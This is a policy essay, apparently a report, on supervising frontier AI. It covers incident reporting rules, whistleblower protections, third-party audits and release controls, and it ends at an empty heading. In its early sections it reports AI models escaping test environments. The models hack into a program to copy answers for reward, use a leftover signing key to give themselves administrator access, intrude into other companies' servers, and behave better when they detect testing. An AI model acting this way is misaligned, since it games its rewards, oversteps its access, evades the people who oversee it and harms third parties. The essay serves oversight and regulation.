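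Even a prompt report might have missed part of the cause. OpenAI found that during one training run its models had learned to look for weaknesses in their environment when their normal tools didn't work, and were sometimes rewarded for it. One model was supposed to recreate a program, but it broke into the original, copied the answer and got a positive reward. Nobody would have filed an incident report about that, so a supervisor could find it only if staff who knew what to look for examined the training records, as US nuclear inspectors examine a plant's monitoring data.

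Axios dates part of the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. On the same day, a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access. If these dates are right, a supervisor with the power to suspend testing could still have prevented some of the damage after the announcement. The AI Office did not get its powers until 2 August.

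### The first information requests

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models received additional questions about their duties on systemic risk. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI providers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until it sent the requests.

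Press reports gave different impressions of who received the requests and why. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests after the hacking incidents. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that there were two sets of requests. She said the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright, but had sent the safety questions only to some developers of the most advanced models because it had already been talking closely with others. She did not name the developers.

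The safety questions covered how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. In both cases, the Office made formal requests when it had learned too little informally, as Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend.

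On 11 September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that Regnier also mentioned the possibility of recalling models, which the Commission had not previously raised in connection with specific incidents. Reminding companies of the most severe measure available takes no effort and may make them more cooperative. But the effect will wear off if the Commission keeps mentioning recalls and never gets close to ordering one.

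The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. At a summit in Dublin in October, Virkkunen spoke about requests to the two companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In late November, Uuk summarized a report on further questions, which covered how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

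Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission was more cautious, saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. More than four months after OpenAI's announcement, it was still at the first formal step. That isn't unusual for a legal investigation, but some developers release a new model in less time. The Future Society and the other groups behind the open letter to EU leaders want the Commission to move on, if necessary, to evaluations and then to market removal and fines.

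### Does the AI Act cover a test that escapes?

The Commission also may not be legally entitled to reports of some incidents, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes that OpenAI's incident probably falls outside the reporting duty for this reason. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may not be reportable.

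Two OpenAI models took part, which complicates the argument for an exemption. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company distinguished from the "pre-release" model involved. The other, which did most of the hacking, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The argument would have been stronger if only the prototype had been involved, although the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same. The exemption does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term to mean planned trials outside the laboratory, so it fits an escape poorly.

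Some people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That view is sensible, because a developer has to assess the risks of a model it sells, and the discovery that this model will break out of a test to find the answers is obviously relevant. The Office could also avoid much of the dispute by evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI offers it in the EU. The power to fine is a separate question, because the break-in happened before that power took effect.

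Clarifying the law would help more than finding a clever way to interpret it. The research exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays inside the laboratory. But if a model gets out and enters somebody else's computers, the developer should have to report the incident, even if the developer never meant to sell the model.

### What companies must report, and how soon

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own rules. The state deadlines below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the EU deadlines for high-risk systems come from *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*.

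| Where | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| All three states | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU | Serious incident with one of the most advanced models | Without undue delay |
| EU | Serious incident with a high-risk system, once those duties apply | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for the most severe or widespread cases |

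The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories more specific deadlines for reporting incidents involving the most advanced models: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

If a developer discovers an incident at noon on 1 March and there is no immediate danger, it must report the incident to New York and Illinois by noon on 4 March and to California by 16 March. A developer that operates in all three states will probably prepare a single report for the earliest deadline, so California's longer deadline will matter little once the other two laws take effect in January 2027.

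A first report made to a short deadline will often be incomplete or wrong. OpenAI did not mention in its 21 July announcement that the models had also used four accounts on other companies' services. It added this a week later, and published the warnings from May and June more than a month after the first announcement. But a supervisor doesn't need the full story to ask whether the company has stopped the test or whether other organizations are in danger. The EU's rule for high-risk systems handles this well by accepting an incomplete report first and a full one later.

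The definitions matter more than the deadlines. As Latham & Watkins explain, a critical safety incident in Illinois can be any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

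OpenAI's incident, the most serious escape of AI models so far, does not fit easily into any of these categories. There were no reports of deaths or injuries, and the damage was presumably far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. The models got around OpenAI's controls, but whether they used deception against the company is debatable. California's version of the last category also excludes behavior during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI could point out that it had been asking the models to hack. OpenAI could therefore argue that state law did not require it to report the incident.

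The EU's definition is broader. Its elements include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). Companies complain that many of these terms are vague. For example, an intrusion into 41 servers might count as serious harm to property, but a developer's lawyers could argue that the servers still worked and that the owner got them back.

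Both approaches focus on harm, so they overlook near misses such as the June alert. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses too. An AI supervisor could require a brief report within 72 hours whenever a model leaves its test environment without permission, even if it has harmed nobody. Some reports would be trivial, and a small office could not investigate them all. But a series of similar reports from one company would be a good reason to send it an information request.

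### Why companies may not report

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but not about at least two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents had used a German-language website as a message board. The other was uncovered by independent security researchers, who found that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack.

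If OpenAI is right about the RubyGems incident, the company may not have had to report it. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" rather narrowly. The weakness in the system is that a company decides how serious its own incidents are, and the supervisor usually learns of a questionable decision only if an outsider discovers the incident.

Companies also have a financial reason not to disclose incidents. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That does not protect the company from customers, journalists or other authorities. About a month after OpenAI's announcement, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face incident, although Alabama is not one of the three states with a frontier AI law. Other attorneys general asked OpenAI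 to preserve documents.

Suppose a developer expects a report to cost it $20 million in lost customers and legal fees. In California, the penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million, so the penalty alone would not make reporting worthwhile even if the developer were certain that the state would find out. A maximum EU fine of €600 million would make it worthwhile if the chance of being caught were more than about 3%, treating euros and dollars as equal. A company that hides an incident also risks a scandal if somebody eventually finds out, which may well worry it more than the penalty.

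Some incidents go unreported because the people who notice them do not understand what they have seen. The staff on call on 27 June had an alert and a test in progress, and they had to decide quickly. They probably did not intend to hide anything from a regulator. OpenAI later announced an internal system to speed up reporting, which should help if staff use it for doubtful cases as well as obvious ones.

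The AI Office can use information requests to find some of the incidents that a company did not report. It could choose a month at random and ask for every alert from that month about a model leaving its test environment, and for the staff's decision on each. It could then compare the alerts with the reports it had received. This would take a few people a few weeks. A company that expected such checks would have a reason to report borderline cases.

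Outsiders are another source of information, as RubyGems and Hugging Face show. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has a complaint tool and a separate channel for companies that build on others' models. California's emergency agency must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as developers. In Texas, complaints are central to enforcement. After receiving a complaint through its website, the attorney general's office can demand a description of an AI system's purpose, training data, outputs and known limitations. Complaints suit people who have had a bad experience with a chatbot, but they are much less useful for dangers that exist only inside a laboratory, where the public cannot see them.

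### Whistleblower channels and protections

Employees are often the best source of information about problems inside a laboratory. Somebody at OpenAI knew about the message board in May and could have told a supervisor as much in one phone call as a long investigation would have found. But employees who report problems may lose their jobs, and they may have trouble finding similar work because the industry has only a few leading companies.

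Illinois law protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to Latham & Watkins, a developer may not retaliate against them for telling the state's emergency agency or other authorities about a violation. The law also protects them if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large frontier developers must have an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

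California has similar protections, which also make it easier for an employee to prove the case. The employee has to show that speaking up contributed to the dismissal. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for a legitimate reason. This burden on the company matters because it usually has most of the relevant documents, and because almost anyone who reports a safety problem will have handled confidential information, which the company could cite as its reason for the dismissal.

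However, these rules protect only employees with safety responsibilities. A cleaner, a recruiter or an engineer who works on something else may also come across evidence of a dangerous model. Other laws may protect them if they report a violation, but protection is less certain if the danger they report is not illegal. Extending these rules to all employees and contractors would place little burden on a responsible developer.

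In the EU, the AI Office has opened its own channel for whistleblowers, and the AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive bans retaliation and covers a wide range of workers. But most of the people who see OpenAI's or Anthropic's internal tests, and so could give the AI Office valuable information, work in the United States. The Office can do little to protect them, and they would normally have to rely on American law if their employer dismissed them.

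### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

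The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An outsider cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A developer must be able to dismiss someone who leaks a model's weights or instructions for an attack, but a company could also use a vague confidentiality policy to punish people for speaking frankly with an evaluator. Contact with METR was especially sensitive at the time because OpenAI had asked it in July to help assess the models' behavior in the Hugging Face incident. The public accounts do not show that the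 disputed communications concerned that work.

Even if Korbak's account is correct, the new state protections might not have helped. California's frontier law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. METR is a private nonprofit, so telling it about a danger is legally different from telling the government, although its staff may understand the danger better than anyone in an attorney general's office. Legislators could fix this by protecting employees who give relevant information in confidence to an evaluator the developer has engaged. The developer could still forbid employees to share weights or other secrets the evaluator does not need.

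## Independent auditors and evaluators

METR, the group at the center of Korbak's account, is one of a small number of outside organizations that test AI models and check developers' claims about them. These organizations can do technical work that most public supervisors lack the staff to do. Illinois will require one kind of outside check from 2028, California is setting up a voluntary scheme, and Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The value of such checks depends on what the evaluators examine, how much they can see and whether they are free to report bad news.

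### Compliance audits and technical evaluations

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what the law and its own framework require, while a technical evaluation tests what the model can do and whether its safeguards work.

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to hire expert attackers before each release and to hold the model back if more than 1% of their attempts get past the classifier. A compliance auditor would check the test results, their date and who approved the release. If the attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, the developer passes. A technical evaluator would attack the classifier, and a team more skilled than the hired attackers might succeed in 10% of attempts. The developer would then have followed its framework even though the safeguard is weak.

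| | Compliance audit | Technical evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Records, interviews, internal controls | Tests of the model, attacks on its safeguards |
| Skills | Auditing and law, with enough technical knowledge to understand the tests | Machine learning, security, biology |
| What it can miss | A weak framework that the developer follows faithfully | A broken promise, or a danger that nobody thought to test for |

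Technical evaluation comes closer to what the public cares about, but its methods are less settled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If an evaluator finds no dangerous ability, the model may be safe, or the evaluator may have had too little time. Some models also detect when they are being tested and may then behave better than usual.

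### The Illinois audit

The Illinois legislature approved the first American audit mandate for frontier developers by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it. The audit rules are in Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

A large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

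The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and any recommendations
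- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

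The assessment of internal controls is the most promising part, because a responsible officer who cannot stop a release is of little use. But the state normally receives the same redacted report as the public. The act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation. Sending the attorney general the full report every time would have been simpler.

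The audit is also limited to Section 10, which deals with frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use and misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, so the act does not require the auditor to check that the developer reported them to the state. An auditor might still notice an unreported incident, since a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. The act gives the auditor a right to "materials" but does not mention a right to test the model. A developer with a vague framework will also find it easy to show that it complied.

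Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence. The firm suggests that companies that already audit cybersecurity could learn what else they need by 2028. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so the first auditors may have only a short period of compliance to examine.

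### California's voluntary scheme

California has repeatedly considered requiring AI audits and then dropped the idea. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several bills that lost their audit requirements in the legislature, including the state's frontier AI law, SB 53. One version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general.

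In September 2026, California enacted two laws that regulate auditors. One of them, SB 813, requires the Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are AI auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing risk. Applicants must submit their proposed benchmarks and methods. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

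No developer has to hire an IVO. The legislature removed both the commission that would have set standards and a proposed legal presumption in favor of verified companies. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed an identified standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A company might still want an audit to reassure customers or insurers.

The companion law sets up a registry of auditors. It applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Companies do not have to hire an auditor, but from 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct one of these audits must first register.

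Registered auditors may not audit systems they helped build. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the work being audited. Their reports must disclose any gaps in the evidence or access they received. Illinois should copy this disclosure rule, because readers who know what the auditor could not see can judge how far to trust the conclusion.

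The law is weaker on jobs after the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there while taking part in the audit, so an auditor can join the company soon after signing the report.

Registration fees may cover the reasonable costs of running the registry, which could make them too high for small auditors. In 2025 the agency expected an earlier version of the program to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If the final version cost $5 million a year and 20 auditors shared it equally, each would pay $250,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a nonprofit with a dozen researchers might not be able to. The state could charge less and pay the difference.

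### Licensed verifiers in Congress

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft would have required large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year to check their compliance and judge whether their risk management was adequate.

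Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the draft in that form. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a separate bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) separates the two jobs. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also need an assessment by an IVO licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

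| | Revenue over the past 36 months | Spending on AI development over the past 36 months | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Compliance audit |
| Very large developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Compliance audit and IVO assessment |

These thresholds would cover some well-funded laboratories that the states' revenue test misses. The standard for the assessments is harder to apply, because an IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe with much confidence, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

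As of 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the break-in at Hugging Face, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to add rules on containing models and vote on the bill that month. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

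If the FRONTIER Act passes, it might replace the Illinois audit. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), promises a uniform national auditing standard in place of a patchwork of state rules.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have given outsiders more access than any of these laws requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners who work full time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

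OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | Must the developer take part? | What the outsider can see | What the public gets |
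|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Yes, if it is large | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | A summary and a redacted report |
| California's IVOs | No | Whatever the developer agrees to | No required report on individual assessments |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Much of what an employee can see | METR's reports, with narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | No | What the agreed scope covers | The assessors' reports, with redactions and possible delays |

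An evaluator who works inside a developer can hear about problems that never appear in the documents an auditor requests. If METR staff had been sitting with the team that saw OpenAI's agents using a message board in May, they might have asked about it at once. This depends on employees feeling free to talk to evaluators. OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers, about a month before it announced its program, may make others hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

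The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. Bank examiners work for the government, which can punish a bank that hides something, and the bank cannot dismiss them. METR's access depends on an agreement with the company. It also has no power to order changes, so its main sanction is publishing its findings. Even bank examiners can become too deferential. After the financial crisis, an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been reluctant to challenge the banks.

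Redactions are reasonable for weights, security details and instructions for attacks. A delay can be reasonable if a weakness needs fixing before outsiders learn of it, but a developer could also use delays to hide bad news until after a launch. A fixed limit on delays, such as 30 days, would reduce this risk, and a note on how much the developer had removed would help readers judge a report.

Anthropic has proposed making something like this compulsory. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its proposal would give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluators would publish their own review, including any disagreement with the developer's overall risk assessment. They could not disclose confidential information but would otherwise be mostly free to publish, including about how the developer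 treated them.

### When the company chooses and pays

Under the Illinois law and in both companies' programs, the developer chooses who examines it and usually pays them. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, even without a bribe.

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for another five years. If a critical report would lose it the client, reporting a problem would cost the firm $5 million. If leaving the problem out carries a 10% chance of being discovered and losing $20 million in other business, the expected cost is $2 million. The firm is then $3 million better off keeping quiet. Reporting the problem would cost less if the chance of discovery rose above 25%.

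The Illinois ban on payments that depend on the result does not solve this, because the developer can pay in full and hire someone else next year. The ban on financial interests helps in other cases. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so it could not hire Goodfire for the Illinois audit if it still owned a stake. But the law does not limit how long one auditor can audit the same developer, and it is unclear whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest. In the year before Enron collapsed, its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, earned more from it in consulting fees than in audit fees.

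Evaluators who take no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. METR has traditionally declined payment for its evaluations, but it needs access to unreleased models to do its work. A developer could give that access to a less critical group instead.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict comes from a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state already required many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

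The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The control group kept the old system. In the other group:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements soon afterward.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate received higher pay.

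The researchers also had pollution measured independently in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

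The plants in the new system then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted the most. This makes sense because the regulator reserved severe penalties for extreme violations, which accurate audits now revealed.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Those may be hard to copy in AI compliance audits. A second team measuring smoke from the same chimney can expect a similar number, but two auditors may disagree about whether a developer "substantially" complied with its framework. Technical evaluations are more like the smoke measurements. A government institute could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests and publish how often the results agreed.

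Random assignment and central payment look practical for AI. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law, and it could collect audit fees the same way. Anthropic's proposal also mentions pooled funding. With perhaps three qualified auditors and a handful of developers, the same auditors would often be assigned to the same developers, but an auditor could no longer lose a client by writing an unwelcome report. Developers would object that they could not refuse an auditor they did not trust with their secrets. The state could let them reject one candidate without giving reasons.

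### New York City's hiring audits

The main problem with New York City's Local Law 144 is that employers largely decide whether it applies to them, and randomly assigning auditors would not have solved that. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use an automated tool to screen candidates have needed an independent bias audit less than a year old. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

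The auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects, and divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply. However, a rejected candidate could use the figure in a discrimination claim.

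For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not determine how many of the others broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgment or counts for more than any other factor. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters have the final say and publish nothing, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from an employer that uses no tool.

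Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, or the published audits may be an unusually favorable sample, because an employer that saw a bad result could stop using the tool or decide that the law did not cover it.

The city's enforcement did little to correct this. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department relied on complaints but had received only two in two years. Operators at the city's information line misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

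Candidates seldom know that software rejected them, so the low number of complaints is not surprising. A better law would have required every large employer to file a short statement of whether it used such a tool and why it thought the law did or did not apply. The city could then have checked a random sample. The frontier laws are less vulnerable to this problem because few companies train such large models, and most of those companies are well known. But developers can still decide for themselves what counts as a material change or a serious risk.

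### Are audit mandates premature?

The most common objection to compulsory audits is that there are too few auditors and no agreed standards. In a letter that the California committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have professional certification, a duty of confidentiality and legal accountability for misconduct. Without these, a company could pay a lot for an unreliable report and expose its trade secrets.

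Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no such standards exist specifically for frontier AI, so the first auditors will have to adapt standards from other fields and decide for themselves what "substantially complied" means. A weak audit may also be worse than none if it leads regulators and customers to stop asking questions.

Supporters reply that nobody will train auditors or write detailed standards until companies have to buy audits. Financial auditing developed partly in this way. In 1933, Congress required independent audits for companies selling securities to the public, but the American profession did not issue its first formal auditing standards until 1939. It issued them after auditors had approved accounts for the drug company McKesson & Robbins that included about $19 million of nonexistent assets. At the time, auditors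 were not normally expected to physically inspect a company's inventory.

This history supports the mandate, but it also shows that standards can take years to develop and may require a scandal first. In *Auditing Work*, a study of New York City's audit mandate, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people in the algorithm auditing industry and found wide disagreement about who was a legitimate auditor. The city's mandate had created some business for auditors but had not settled what a good audit was.

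California's approach has the opposite weakness. The state will develop criteria for IVOs, but no developer has to hire one, so an auditing firm has little reason to take on expensive specialists. The two states' laws may work better together. Illinois's law creates demand for auditors, and by 2028 California should have criteria that a developer could use to choose an auditor for Illinois. The long delay before the Illinois audits begin also answers much of the trade groups' objection, if someone writes standards in the meantime.

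The case for waiting is stronger for technical judgments than for compliance audits. An auditor can find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised, or whether managers overruled the safety officer, without any new science. Deciding whether a model is safe enough is far harder, and if a law required auditors to give a confident yes or no, they would probably give one even if the evidence did not justify it.

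### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed giving private verifiers a much larger role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments cannot write detailed AI rules fast enough or hire enough experts to enforce them. Their alternative has three layers:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
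2. It licenses private regulators that show they can achieve those outcomes, each with its own methods.
3. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.

The private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's proposal would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could pay enough to attract experts. The government would supervise them and revoke the license of any that failed to deliver the required outcomes. The private regulators would write many of the detailed requirements themselves, whereas an auditor in Illinois checks a company against existing rules.

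The FRONTIER Act's IVO assessments are close to this idea. Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers under one public standard instead of fixing a single testing method in law. An IVO could lose its license if a model it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer then failed to make. This protects honest verifiers, but it also gives them a reason to list every conceivable weakness in case something goes wrong.

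Companies may choose the most lenient regulator, and Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring outcomes. That could work for self-driving cars, because accidents are frequent enough for the government to identify a poor regulator within months. It works badly for catastrophes. If a lenient regulator oversaw five developers and each had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the government would wait 200 years on average for the first one, and the regulator's record would look perfect until then.

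The market would also be very small. If seven developers each spent $3 million a year on verification, their combined $21 million would pay for about 50 specialists at $400,000 each. That might support three firms, and losing a single client could ruin one of them.

Licensing could still be useful for frontier AI if the government checked the verifiers' work directly instead of waiting for disasters. The government could give each verifier a model with a hidden flaw and see which ones found it, or repeat some of their tests, as in Gujarat. It could also assign verifiers to developers. This would reduce the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted, but verifiers could still compete for a license and for more assignments by finding problems that others missed.

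## Permission before release

A release control applies before customers get the model, whereas an auditor in Illinois will examine what a developer has already done, often while customers are using the model.

Under ordinary supervision, a developer can release a model when it likes, and a regulator that wants to stop the release must show that something is wrong. A release control moves the burden of proof to the developer, which must show that the model is safe enough. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is for frontier models, because whoever has the burden of proof then loses.

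Delaying a release for review also has a cost. If a model would be worth $10 million a day to its developer and users, a 30-day review costs $300 million even if the reviewers find nothing. If they are looking for a danger that would cause $50 billion in damage, the review is worthwhile only if it has more than a 0.6% chance of preventing that damage, and nobody can say with much confidence whether it does.

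### Licenses, blocking powers and early access

Release controls take three main forms, which differ most in what happens if the government does nothing.

| Form | If the government does nothing | Who has to prove the case? |
|---|---|---|
| License | The model stays off the market | The developer |
| Mandatory testing with a power to block | The developer can release the model after the tests | The developer supplies the evidence; the government must justify a block |
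| Voluntary early access | The developer can release the model | Nobody |

An understaffed licensing agency therefore holds up safe models, while an understaffed agency with a power to block lets dangerous ones through.

Voluntary access is the mildest form of review before release. The James Madison Institute prefers it to licensing and points out that since 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI, the federal testing institute, examine models before release. This gives the government time to warn banks and utilities about a new danger, but no power to delay the release.

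### The June executive order

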